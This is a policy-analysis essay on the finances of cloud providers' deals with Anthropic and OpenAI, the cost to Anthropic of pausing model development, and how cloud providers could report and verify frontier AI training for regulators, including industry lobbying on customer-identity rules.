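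AI suppliers are also funding customers who cannot yet fund themselves. Their sales then depend on investors continuing to fund those customers, and if investors stop, the supplier loses both the customer and its investment. Today's deals are larger. Amazon has invested or promised to invest up to $83 billion in Anthropic and OpenAI, about 45% of its cloud business's current annual sales. Unlike Lucent, though, Amazon also has a giant retail business.

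The comparison is weaker on demand. By most estimates, less than 5% of America's long-distance fibre was carrying traffic in 2002, whereas cloud providers are turning customers away. Nobody has shown that a developer bought unwanted compute to make a provider's accounts look better, as Winstar did with Lucent's equipment. Lucent also mostly lent to its customers, and a loan that falls due can push a weak customer into bankruptcy, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft mostly hold shares in developers, which never fall due. But shareholders are paid last in a bankruptcy and usually get nothing.

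The AI boom looks worse than the fibre boom in one respect, because chips lose their value much sooner. Fibre lasts for decades, and companies that bought bankrupt networks cheaply used them for years. A chip that sits in a warehouse until 2031 will be worth very little, so if demand fails, the providers can't wait for it to come back.

### Is the demand real?

Zitron argued in May that OpenAI and Anthropic made up at least 70% of all AI revenue, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were justifying trillions in spending with purchases by these two companies, which could pay only with other people's money. For example, he estimated that Anthropic accounted for about 80% of the AI revenue of Amazon's cloud, which Amazon had said was running at over $15 billion a year. He had earlier obtained a figure of about $519 million for Anthropic's spending with Amazon in one month of 2025, and he assumed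 that this had since doubled, to a rate of roughly $12 billion a year.

The 80% figure depends on a guess about the doubling, but it fits what is known of Anthropic's growth. Zitron's comparison with capital spending is wrong because he divides one month of Amazon's AI revenue by several years of capital spending, which gives 0.4%. A full year of that revenue is about 5% of the spending, and Microsoft's equivalent is 12.6%, compared with Zitron's 1%. These are still low returns on equipment that may last five or six years, although much of that equipment was not yet running or was serving ordinary cloud customers.

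He also assumed Anthropic was planning a loss of $11 billion in 2026. Anthropic has since reported an operating profit for the second quarter and a fairly small operating loss for the third, so "two loss-making customers" now describes OpenAI much better than Anthropic.

Microsoft argues that its demand is broad and its problem is a lack of capacity. Azure grew 48% in the September quarter despite the late deliveries. More than 120,000 customers use Foundry, its service for building AI applications, and Foundry's revenue more than tripled in a year. According to Tunguz, Hood disclosed that companies other than frontier developers supplied nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June. When an analyst asked about the mix of customers in October, Nadella said that selling a lot of capacity to four customers is "not a business as far as I'm concerned", and that he would sell to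 them only at the right price.

Demand from many customers can still be fragile. S&P accepts that demand is strong today but warns that it could reverse if AI developers cannot raise money or "stop subsidizing their customers". A bank, for example, may be paying less for a model than it costs to develop and run, with the developer's investors covering the rest. If those investors stop, the price rises and the bank buys less. The 2026 chip shortage is also poor evidence of demand in later years, when the largest contracts deliver most of their capacity. Even with a binding OpenAI contract, a provider can collect only what OpenAI is able to pay.

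The big clouds could survive much of this. Microsoft made an operating profit of $45.9 billion in the September quarter. If OpenAI had paid nothing and Microsoft's costs had stayed the same, that profit would still have been about $36 billion. Without Anthropic's rent, Amazon's cloud would have made at least $11.6 billion instead of $17.8 billion, even if Amazon had received every dollar that Anthropic did not spend with SpaceX. Both companies would also have to write down their stakes in the AI labs, and they would own many chips in a falling market.

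Oracle has no such cushion. It has $117 billion in bond debt, more than any other American company outside finance except Amazon, according to *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026). S&P forecasts a $42 billion cash deficit for this fiscal year, even assuming that customers pay in advance.

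## Do the deals push AI developers to keep racing?

Oracle needs OpenAI to keep paying, and a developer can keep paying its suppliers only while its own customers keep paying it. Anthropic is the best case to study because it has published both its accounts and its obligations to suppliers, which run until 2045. Kahn reports that about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

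Anthropic told investors that it "must grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments. It also expects its growth rate to fall over time. To narrow the gap between its revenue and its commitments, it offers cheaper rates to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums.

### What falls due and what Anthropic has

The $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026 is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate, which would be $67.8 billion. The amount due was $69.8 billion in a filing eight days earlier.

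The bills then get larger. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic expects them to total $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. After the first year, about $381 billion remains for the following 39 months, or $117 billion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute. To cover $117 billion a year at that ratio, it would need annual revenue of about $202 billion, three times its present level.

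Anthropic has plenty of money for now. Sean counts $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, plus $14.8 billion of unused credit. The share sales in November raised about $117.6 billion before fees. Together, the cash and the share sales come to roughly $249 billion, about three and a half times the first year's bill.

Anthropic's revenue over the next year is much harder to predict. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that sales in the four quarters after September would total $193.6 billion if they keep growing at the third quarter's rate, but $81.7 billion if growth keeps slowing as sharply as it did between the second and third quarters. The lower figure would leave Anthropic only $11 billion for salaries and everything else after its compute commitments.

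Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company has to order computing capacity years before it knows what the capacity will earn. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario it expects to beat about nine times in ten. That leaves a margin for weak demand, but he did not say whether the margin would also cover a deliberate pause.

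### What a pause would cost

If Anthropic alone stopped building more capable models but kept selling its existing ones, it would still owe $70.7 billion in the first year and about $117 billion in each later year. Its other costs ran at about $23 billion a year in the third quarter, excluding a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for donations. The table assumes that these costs stay the same, that Anthropic starts with $249 billion and that nobody invests more.

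| Sales during the pause | Shortfall in the first year | Shortfall in each later year | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the third-quarter level | $26 billion | $72 billion | about 4 years |
| Fall by half at once | $59 billion | $106 billion | a little under 3 years |

So Anthropic could afford to pause for a year. It would use up between a tenth and a quarter of its money, and its share price would probably fall. The larger cost would be lost growth. If sales stayed flat instead of following the faster of the two paths, Anthropic would take in about $126 billion less revenue in a year, and it would still have to pay for the contracts it signed in expectation of that growth.

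The first months might even be profitable, because the freed chips could serve customers whose usage Anthropic now limits. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned roughly $4 to $6 of revenue for each dollar of compute that served customers, based on the rough split between research and customer use given earlier. If it moved $1 billion of research compute to customers and found buyers at the same rate, it would gain $4 billion to $6 billion in sales. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) base a proposal for slowing AI development on this kind of shift.

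The gain would last only while customers still wanted the older models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI, blames part of the company's weak third quarter on a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals'. He also says business may be seasonal, so the quarter doesn't clearly show how much the models mattered. But if customers leave when a developer falls slightly behind for a few months, it would probably lose many of them in a year without new models.

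OpenAI would find a pause harder. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in signed compute contracts, and OpenAI's costs in 2025 were 2.6 times its revenue. OpenAI therefore needs investors to keep putting money in, and they are paying for future growth.

### Is there a way out of the contracts?

The published descriptions of Anthropic's three big cloud contracts mention exits for a supplier's serious breach and for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver, but no relief if a law, a regulator or Anthropic's own safety decision stops it from training.

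That is weak evidence that no such clause exists. Zinner reports that the Google and Amazon minimums are subject to "certain adjustments and exceptions", and outsiders cannot check what the exceptions are. Rijo's list of the prospectus exhibits includes a chip lease and two office leases but no hosting contract with Google, Amazon or Microsoft. Anthropic redacted much of what it did file, using a rule that lets companies withhold terms they consider confidential and not material.

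Many commercial contracts have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an event outside its control, such as a war or a new law, makes its duties impossible. Such clauses might not help a developer that stopped training, because they often exclude the duty to pay. Even without that exclusion, a ban on training would not make paying rent impossible, since the developer could still use the chips to serve customers. The clause would almost certainly not cover a safety decision that Anthropic made for itself, since that decision would be within its control.

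Part of the $213.8 billion that is conditional or open to termination depends on regulators, because some suppliers still need approvals. If a city refused a permit for a data center, Anthropic might not have to pay that part. But the supplier is the one that needs these approvals, so a law against training larger models would not clearly release Anthropic from paying. Little of this money is due in the next year.

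Anthropic can end its leases from SpaceX more easily, because it can give 90 days' notice from early 2027. Cape Fear Advisors assumes Anthropic would drop these leases first.

These questions could soon become practical. Rijo found new wording in the November filing about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules for its models as they improve. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress, which would bring extra safety rules into force. EconoTimes reported that in the same month, nonprofit groups in California asked a court to bar five groups of developers from building or deploying more capable systems. If the extra rules or a court order led to a halt, Anthropic's suppliers could keep billing it under the published terms.

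A clause that suspended payments during a halt would shift the risk to the cloud providers. The Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums together average about $35 billion a year. If a pause suspended them for a year, the providers would lose that rent on chips they had already bought, unless they found other tenants. They would want a higher price for taking that risk. The premium that Anthropic pays for short-term capacity gives some idea of how much the freedom to stop would cost.

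### How much say the providers have

Non-voting shares, caps on Google's and Amazon's stakes, and a board majority elected by a trust prevent the three big providers from outvoting a decision by Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. This would give them more legal room than most directors to choose safety over profit.

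The trust might not be able to stop the founders if they wanted to keep racing. Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, and he points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The same arrangement protects a founder who wants to slow down from an impatient supplier.

Promises of more investment give the providers less influence than they did a year ago. The conditions on Google's and Amazon's remaining money still reward growth, but the roughly $25 billion that Anthropic can still request is about a tenth of what it already holds. In early 2025, when Anthropic's compute bill was twice its revenue, a threat to withhold money would have been far more serious.

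Having several suppliers also protects Anthropic, but less than one might expect from how many there are. The minimum it must spend with Google is about 13% of its total spending commitments, or roughly 31% including the systems built on Google's chips that it leases through Broadcom. Amazon's minimum is 12%, but the cloud providers' marketplaces also bring in more than two-fifths of Anthropic's sales. A provider could hurt Anthropic by promoting its own model there, even without voting on Anthropic's decisions.

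### What the competition authorities found

In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC used its power to demand documents for the study. Its staff found that the cloud companies had obtained, to varying degrees, consultation rights, some control rights and some exclusivity. The deals also required the developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud.

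The FTC staff raised three concerns about competition. The partnerships could make it harder for other companies to get compute and skilled engineers, and costly for the developers to switch clouds. The partnerships also gave the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that rivals might not have. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law or order any changes.

The spending requirement has since grown. The minimum Anthropic must now spend with Amazon is more than three times the total Amazon has invested or still promises to invest in Anthropic.

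The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked whether each partnership counted as a merger that it could investigate. It decided that none did.

| Partnership | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK sales were not above £70 million, and the two companies' combined UK market share was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic |
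| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 but had not moved up to control |

Material influence, the lowest level of control in UK merger law, means that one company can affect another's commercial policy but not dictate it. The Microsoft decision is the most informative of the three because the CMA accepted that a cloud provider had material influence over a frontier developer. The CMA also warned that its decision did not mean there were no competition concerns.

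The CMA did not decide whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic's business was too small to qualify for review. Anthropic would probably pass the size test today, since the threshold is now £100 million in UK sales, which is about 3% of its worldwide sales in 2025. In July 2025, a separate CMA inquiry into cloud services recommended considering special conduct rules for Amazon and Microsoft, but it was mainly concerned with the cost of switching clouds and Microsoft's software licences.

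None of these reviews examined whether the deals speed up AI development. Competition authorities generally want rivals to compete harder, so fixing every problem the FTC staff listed could make developers race faster. Without exclusive terms, for instance, developers could buy compute from more suppliers.

### Would developers race anyway?

There is a good case that the contracts only fund a race that developers would run anyway. Google trains Gemini in its own data centers and has no minimum spending commitment to an outside cloud on the scale of Anthropic's. Meta has no investment-for-compute deal of this kind. Yet both are among the biggest spenders on data centers.

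Anthropic's behavior also suggests that spending minimums aren't what is currently pushing it to buy compute. A minimum puts pressure on a company only if it would otherwise spend less, and Anthropic currently wants more compute than its long contracts supply. About half of its third-quarter compute bill went on expensive short-term capacity. 东方财富网's *Anthropic新增微软、谷歌云计算合同承诺逾100亿美元* (2026) reports that Lambda, a neocloud, missed a deadline to finish a data center, which gave Anthropic the right to cancel a $34.9 billion lease. Anthropic said it had no plans to do so.

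When Anthropic (2026) announced more capacity from Google and Broadcom in April, it said it was building to serve "the exponential growth we have seen in our customer base". A company selling to investors has reason to describe its spending this way, but the usage limits and short-term rentals support the explanation. Mowshowitz also interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. That fear would remain even if Anthropic could leave every contract at a week's notice.

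Even if the deals only finance the race, they matter, because few developers could have paid for it themselves. Without Google's and Amazon's investments, Anthropic would have had to find other backers in early 2025, when customer revenue covered only about half of its compute bill, and it might have found them later or on worse terms. The deals probably sped up the race in those years, though nobody can say by how much.

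The contracts also leave a developer owing money even if it decides to slow down. In June 2026 Amodei renewed his argument that governments should be able to block AI systems that are too dangerous. Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026) reports that on the same day a group including Apollo, Blackstone and Broadcom announced that it was seeking about $35 billion to supply Anthropic with more than a gigawatt of compute. The argument and the deal are compatible if Anthropic will slow down only when its rivals must do so too, which is how Mowshowitz reads its prospectus. A law that bound every developer would remove the fear of losing customers to a rival's newer model, but Anthropic would still owe rent on its compute, and each new contract adds to that rent.

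Rivalry and customer demand currently explain Anthropic's spending better than its minimums do. The minimums will matter more from late 2027, when the yearly bill rises well above today's revenue. If demand has slowed by then, Anthropic will have a strong financial reason to release new models quickly even if it would rather wait.

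## How could cloud providers be used to oversee AI training?

A government that wanted to limit the training of larger models would first have to find out who is training what. Developers could report this themselves, but each has a reason to understate its work if it suspects its rivals are doing so. The cloud providers that rent them chips already hold much of this information because they need it for billing.

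### Why regulators look at compute

Chips are harder to hide than algorithms or datasets, which anyone can copy in minutes without other people noticing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the three properties that most proposals rely on: outsiders can detect the buildings and electricity that a large training run needs, suppliers can refuse to provide chips, and anyone with the usage records can count the work the chips do.

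Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A regulator could therefore cover most of it with records from five companies, and could ignore nearly all of their customers because very few train frontier models. The list of important suppliers changes quickly, though. SpaceX is not among the five, so a rule written only for them would have missed Anthropic's use of Colossus 1.

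Some governments have already tied legal duties to the amount of compute used in training, measured in operations (single multiplications or additions). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and a US executive order, revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. Ansari points out that these rules depend on developers' own figures, which regulators have no independent technical way to check.

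### Four jobs for a provider

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that providers could fill this gap. They compare providers to airlines, which check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding to people who break the rules. They propose four roles.

| Role | What the provider would do | Can it do this now? |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect the buildings, chips and networks so that nobody steals a model | Against opportunistic thieves, but not state-backed hackers |
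| Record keeper | Keep data on who used how much compute | Yes, mostly from records it already has |
| Verifier | Check who the customer is and whether its use matches what it declared | Largely, except for details of the code and data |
| Enforcer | Refuse, reduce or cut off service | Yes for a whole account, but not for one particular model |

The second and third roles build on *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). A know-your-customer rule requires a business to verify who its customers are and, in some versions, to report certain activities. Banks have followed such rules for decades to make money laundering harder. Cloud providers would have far fewer customers to investigate than banks do, because the rule would apply only to customers whose compute use exceeds a high threshold.

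### One rule from start to finish

Suppose a law requires a provider to check and report any customer that could use more than 10²⁶ operations, and a company asks to rent 100,000 chips.

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider first collects the customer's proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and senior managers, and details of every beneficial owner, meaning a person who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. It checks these against public registers and government lists of restricted companies. It also asks what the compute is for and whether the customer will sublet any of it.

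*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes adding software that searches company filings for hidden owners in high-risk cases. Such software can miss a well-disguised owner if its data is out of date, and a check before the sale can't show what the customer does afterwards. A US rule in force since November 2026 already requires data centers to get a licence for their advanced chips if they supply "significant" compute to companies with a Chinese parent (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design*, 2026).

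Next, the provider estimates how much work the chips will do. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula:

$$\text{operations} = \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilization} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{number of chips}$$

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that it actually reaches. It is well below 100% in training because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. If each chip can do 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and utilization is 35%, the whole cluster does

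$$100{,}000 \times 2 \times 10^{15} \times 0.35 = 7 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations a second}$$

$$\frac{10^{26}}{7 \times 10^{19}} \approx 1.43 \text{ million seconds} \approx 16.5 \text{ days}$$

That is about 40 million chip-hours, the unit on the customer's bill. A provider that can't measure utilization has to assume a figure. If it assumes 50%, the customer reaches the threshold in 11.6 days, and if it assumes 25%, in 23 days. Under a very cautious rule, the provider would assume 100%, which would trigger the duty after 5.8 days, long before any real job of that size had finished.

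The provider then compares the running total with the threshold. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80%, which would come after about 8 and 13 days here. The second warning leaves little more than three days to investigate a company's owners, so the provider needs to do most of the investigation when it signs the contract. That should be possible, because customers have to talk to a sales team to rent 100,000 chips, and the provider can tell from the size of the order that the customer could cross the threshold within weeks.

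A customer's total compute is only an upper limit on the size of any single training run. Egan and Heim estimate that a whole project uses two to four times as much compute as its final run, because researchers try out many designs along the way. A customer that has used 10²⁶ operations may therefore have trained a model with a quarter to half of that. It could also have trained several small models, in which case it would tell the provider, which would check whether the customer's pattern of use fits.

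How soon a provider reports depends on the purpose of the rule. Avellar and Grunewald propose reports twice a year, listing each customer's total compute. That suits an audit, but the customer in the example could complete eleven runs of this size between reports. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers might protect privacy by reporting only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. They also describe a stricter option, in which a developer must prove it has notified the government before it gets access to the chips. Of these options, only the last would let a regulator step in before training starts.

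Finally, the provider may have to refuse or suspend service. Egan and Heim propose ending a customer's access if the customer reaches the threshold without completing the checks. A provider could also slow a job down during an investigation, much as a bank holds a suspicious payment. The law would need to spell out this duty and give the customer a way to appeal. Without a legal duty, a provider that cut off a developer on its own judgement might breach its contract and release the developer from its minimum commitment.

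The threshold also becomes outdated. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, a tenfold increase in roughly 20 months. A threshold that covers only the largest run today will therefore cover many ordinary ones in two years. More efficient training methods also let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations, so some of those models could fall below the threshold. Egan and Heim want government and industry to review the threshold regularly for both reasons.

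### What a provider can see

A provider can do all of this without reading the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues interviewed providers and read their privacy policies to find out what they already collect.

| Information | What it reveals | Does the provider have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips ordered and hours billed | The largest job the customer could have run | Yes |
| Network layout and traffic | Whether chips could be working on the same job | Yes |
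| Power draw | How hard the chips are working, and often on what kind of job | Yes |
| Activity inside each machine | A closer count of operations | Some providers collect it |
| Code, data and the model itself | What the customer is building and whether it ran safety tests | No |

Training and inference look different from outside. A frontier training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, and the chips exchange a lot of data with each other but little with the internet. In research that Heim and colleagues cite, software trained on such signals recognized AI jobs with 95% accuracy. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used only the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip to distinguish training from inference and non-AI work, with 97% accuracy on models their software had not seen.

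Because frontier training is rare, most alarms could be false even at these accuracy rates. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs in a quarter and ten are frontier training. Software that is right 95% of the time would flag nine or ten of those and about 50 of the other 990, so five out of six alarms would be false. At 97% accuracy, three out of four would be false. A provider would do better to filter jobs by size first and then compare the remaining ones with what customers declared.

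Better chips could make the records harder to fake. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), hardware-backed measurements would give more confidence that a report came from the chips under supervision. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own operations, but Ansari considers those counters weak evidence against a dishonest operator because Nvidia designed them for debugging. He cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common, which would be some time between 2032 and 2034 if the work began now.

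Some chips also have a sealed area that keeps code and data hidden even from the data center's owner. In principle, a customer could use this area to prove one fact, such as having run a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. Nobody has fully demonstrated this at the scale of frontier training.

### Training that a provider misses

Anthropic rents from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX for ordinary commercial reasons, and each can count only the compute it supplies. To find the total, a regulator would have to add up their figures, or the providers would have to compare records directly, though US competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other about their customers. Egan and Heim note that the authorities have accepted similar sharing of information about cybersecurity threats, and that two companies can use cryptographic methods to find the customers they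 have in common without revealing the rest.

In 2024 Heim and colleagues argued that hiding a very large run this way would be hard because few providers had enough chips. That is still a reasonable point about customers who want to hide a run, but it doesn't help when a customer is honest and nobody has added up its total compute.

Training in a developer's own data centers is harder to oversee. When Google trains Gemini, there is no outside customer to identify or bill to check, and the same is true of Meta's models and Grok. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to internal use too, with direct inspections by the regulator if necessary. More training could move beyond cloud providers' oversight, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both reportedly interested in owning compute, according to Epoch AI. Under the Anthropic Direct plan, a law would also have to specify whether Anthropic or the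 partners running its data centers must keep the records.

A training threshold also misses capability gains made after training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Better tools and specialized data can have a similar effect. These methods cost little compared with training a new model, and none of them adds to the training total.

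Providers could also monitor inference, but Goemans and colleagues doubt that this is practical yet. Someone who uses a model to search for security holes might need no more compute than an ordinary heavy user, and inspecting customers' queries would raise privacy problems and cost a lot. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company would have to do some of the monitoring, but their objections seem sound, especially the one about compute.

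### When the checker is also rival, landlord and shareholder

Google would be a strange choice to oversee Anthropic, since it is Anthropic's cloud provider, shareholder and rival. Heim and colleagues warn that close partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both gain from rapid progress.

Google has good financial reasons to overlook a breach by Anthropic. Its minimum contract with Anthropic averages about $1.4 billion a month, so suspending service could put a lot of revenue at risk. Its shares in Anthropic matter more. If news of a violation cut Anthropic's value by 10%, Google's stake would lose about $14.7 billion at the public offering price.

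As a competitor, though, Google might gain from reporting too readily or checking slowly, since a delay to Claude would help Gemini. Errors could therefore go in either direction, and a regulator could not correct for them by assuming that providers always report too little. The scheme would also require Anthropic to tell Google more about its plans, adding to the sensitive information that already worried the FTC's staff.

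The ownership check would not expose the problem. It covers individuals who hold at least 25% of a company, so it would miss Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic. It would miss even Microsoft's 27% of OpenAI, since no single person holds 25% of OpenAI through Microsoft.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that a lead auditor hold no direct shares in the AI company it examines, and that everyone else involved disclose theirs. It also recommends public registers of conflicts and a waiting period for staff who move between auditor and client. Under the shareholding rule, Amazon and Google could not lead an audit of Anthropic, and Microsoft could not lead one of OpenAI. Oracle and SpaceX would probably pass, but they depend heavily on rent from OpenAI and Anthropic, so none of the main suppliers is really independent.

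Avellar and Grunewald propose that outside auditors accredited by the US government review whether companies have done their customer checks properly. An automated system would also compare the customer reports with records of chip sales and flag missing reports. They designed this for chip exporters, but it could work for cloud providers too. No accreditation system exists yet, and the agency that would run it is short of money and staff.

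Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, a whistleblower scheme and, later, licences that a provider could lose for breaking the rules. They would also consider using competition law to limit the partnerships that create the strongest incentive to collude. That would address the source of the conflict of interest, but it would be very hard now that Amazon and Google own so much of Anthropic.

Banking shows how much penalties matter. Egan and Heim recount that American banks mostly ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, when nobody enforced them. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. A fine of that size would not deter a company with $14.7 billion at stake, so the threat would have to be much larger, such as losing access to new chips.

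The conflict would also do less damage if providers only counted chip-hours and someone else interpreted the counts. False counts are fairly easy to catch when the customer is a separate company. If Google under-reported Anthropic's chip-hours, the figures would not match Anthropic's invoices or the site's electricity use. The two companies would have to falsify their records together, and an employee of either could report them. Google's own training of Gemini produces no such invoices, so a regulator would have to rely on power readings, chip sales records and site visits.

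## Have cloud providers backed or fought rules on who can rent compute?

Amazon, Microsoft and their trade associations opposed much of the main US proposal to make cloud providers check their customers, and the Commerce Department never finished it. The two companies also reportedly backed a bill that would have given them priority over Chinese buyers for Nvidia's chips. Both positions are consistent with self-interest, which would lead a provider to support rules that secure its supply or burden a rival, and to resist rules that reduce its sales or make it liable for its customers. But some objections to the customer-check proposal were valid, and the proposal would not have affected the providers' biggest AI customers.

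### Renting a chip was not an export

US export controls cover goods, software and technology that go abroad. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, advised that they did not cover selling computing capacity over the internet. It repeated the advice in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore still rent them in another country.

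The first attempt to identify who was renting compute was a response to hacking and had little to do with AI. Hackers were using American servers to steal data, then moving to new ones before investigators caught up. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The department asked for comments that September and received 21.

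President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a second duty, to report foreign customers who train large AI models. Commerce put both duties into one proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Providers would have had to run an identity-checking program and make sure foreign companies reselling their services ran one too. The Commerce Secretary could have ordered providers to restrict accounts from particular countries or people. A provider with a good enough program for preventing abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks, but not from the AI reports.

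The AI reports covered only foreign customers, so Microsoft and Amazon would not have had to report OpenAI or Anthropic, which are American. The cloud providers' resistance is therefore weak evidence of whether they would accept scrutiny of the customers that bring in most of their income from renting out AI compute.

### What the companies asked for

Commerce received nearly 500 comments on the proposal (Friedman, *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*). In its letter, Amazon called the rule ineffective and warned that it risked "potentially driving customers to foreign cloud infrastructure providers" (Friedman 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Microsoft accepted some checks but wanted Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer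 requirements for cloud service providers*).

The trade associations gave more detail. BSA (2024), a software industry group whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, went through the proposal clause by clause.

| In the proposal | What BSA asked for |
|---|---|
| Customers might have to wait for the identity check before using an account | Access while the check is under way |
| Keep identity records for two years after an account closes | 90 days at most |
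| Record the address from which the customer will use the service | Drop it |
| Certify the program every year | Certify only after a significant change |
| Close the accounts of resellers that make no good-faith effort to prevent abuse | Drop it |
| Report foreign customers who train large models that could help hackers | Make the customer report, and only above a set amount of compute, such as 10²⁶ operations |

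BSA wrote that know-your-customer rules "can play an important role" if they target the most capable models, which is close to what Egan and Heim had proposed. Commerce's identity checks were far broader. They would have covered anyone abroad who rented a server, and in practice Americans too, because a provider can't tell which customers are foreign until it has checked all of them.

The last row of the table would have changed the most, because BSA would have handed the reporting back to the developers, who have reasons to understate their own training. BSA argued that providers often lack the information the rule demanded and can't tell what a customer is using a large block of chips for. The first point is sound, but the second is too strong because training and inference look quite different from outside.

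BSA also made a legal argument based on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law that restricts what cloud companies can tell the government about their customers without a warrant or similar legal process. A department cannot normally override an act of Congress by regulation, so even a government determined to go ahead would have had to answer this objection.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon and Google, was more hostile to the proposal. In its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), CCIA argued that Commerce was exceeding its powers because the proposal relied on a law that lets the president regulate foreign transactions in an emergency, while checking every customer would also cover transactions between Americans. CCIA also predicted that foreign governments would copy the rule and use it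 to find dissidents and journalists, and that providers would stop offering some free security services because checking each user would cost too much.

Most of the industry's case was that identity checks don't stop hackers, who can use a stolen identity or break into somebody else's account. In a joint letter, CCIA (2024) and ten other associations cited a report by the president's telecommunications advisory committee that reached the same conclusion. Industry executives sit on that committee, so its report is weaker support than its official status suggests. The argument is reasonable for someone who needs one cheap server for an afternoon, but much weaker for a company that has to negotiate a contract for 100,000 chips.

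Amazon's warning about losing customers has the same weakness. A website owner can move to a European or Asian host in a day, but a foreign developer who wants to train a frontier model has far fewer places to go, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Still, Fortune (2024) reported that US cloud companies worried they would be at a disadvantage unless allied countries adopted similar rules.

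The associations preferred programs that watch for suspicious behavior instead of checking identities. In a joint letter, they wrote that members were "in many instances" already doing this, so the preference suited their members, though it may also have been right. Commerce could have recognized a program that a big provider already ran, exempting the provider from the new duty at little cost. However, CCIA complained that the proposed exemption had no deadline for a decision, no appeal and no protection if the government withdrew it. Without these safeguards, a provider could not have relied on the exemption.

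### Small hosts objected too

Large companies sometimes welcome regulation because they can afford it and their smaller competitors can't. Identity checks on cloud customers could have worked this way. Suppose each check costs $20. A provider with a million accounts would pay $20 million, which is about an hour of sales for Amazon's cloud business. A small web host with 50,000 customers who each pay $200 a year would pay $1 million, a tenth of its annual revenue.

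Both the hyperscalers and the small hosts opposed the proposal, though on that reasoning the hyperscalers should have supported it. i2Coalition (2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized internet infrastructure companies, signed the joint letter alongside CCIA. So the hyperscalers either did not see the rule as a way to hurt small rivals or thought they would lose more from losing foreign customers than they would gain.

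NetChoice (2024), an association whose members include Amazon and Google but not their competitor Microsoft, criticized the identity checks and then urged the government to reduce its "overreliance on Microsoft" after recent security breaches. That request had little to do with who rents compute, but it shows that the cloud companies' shared opposition did not make them allies on other issues.

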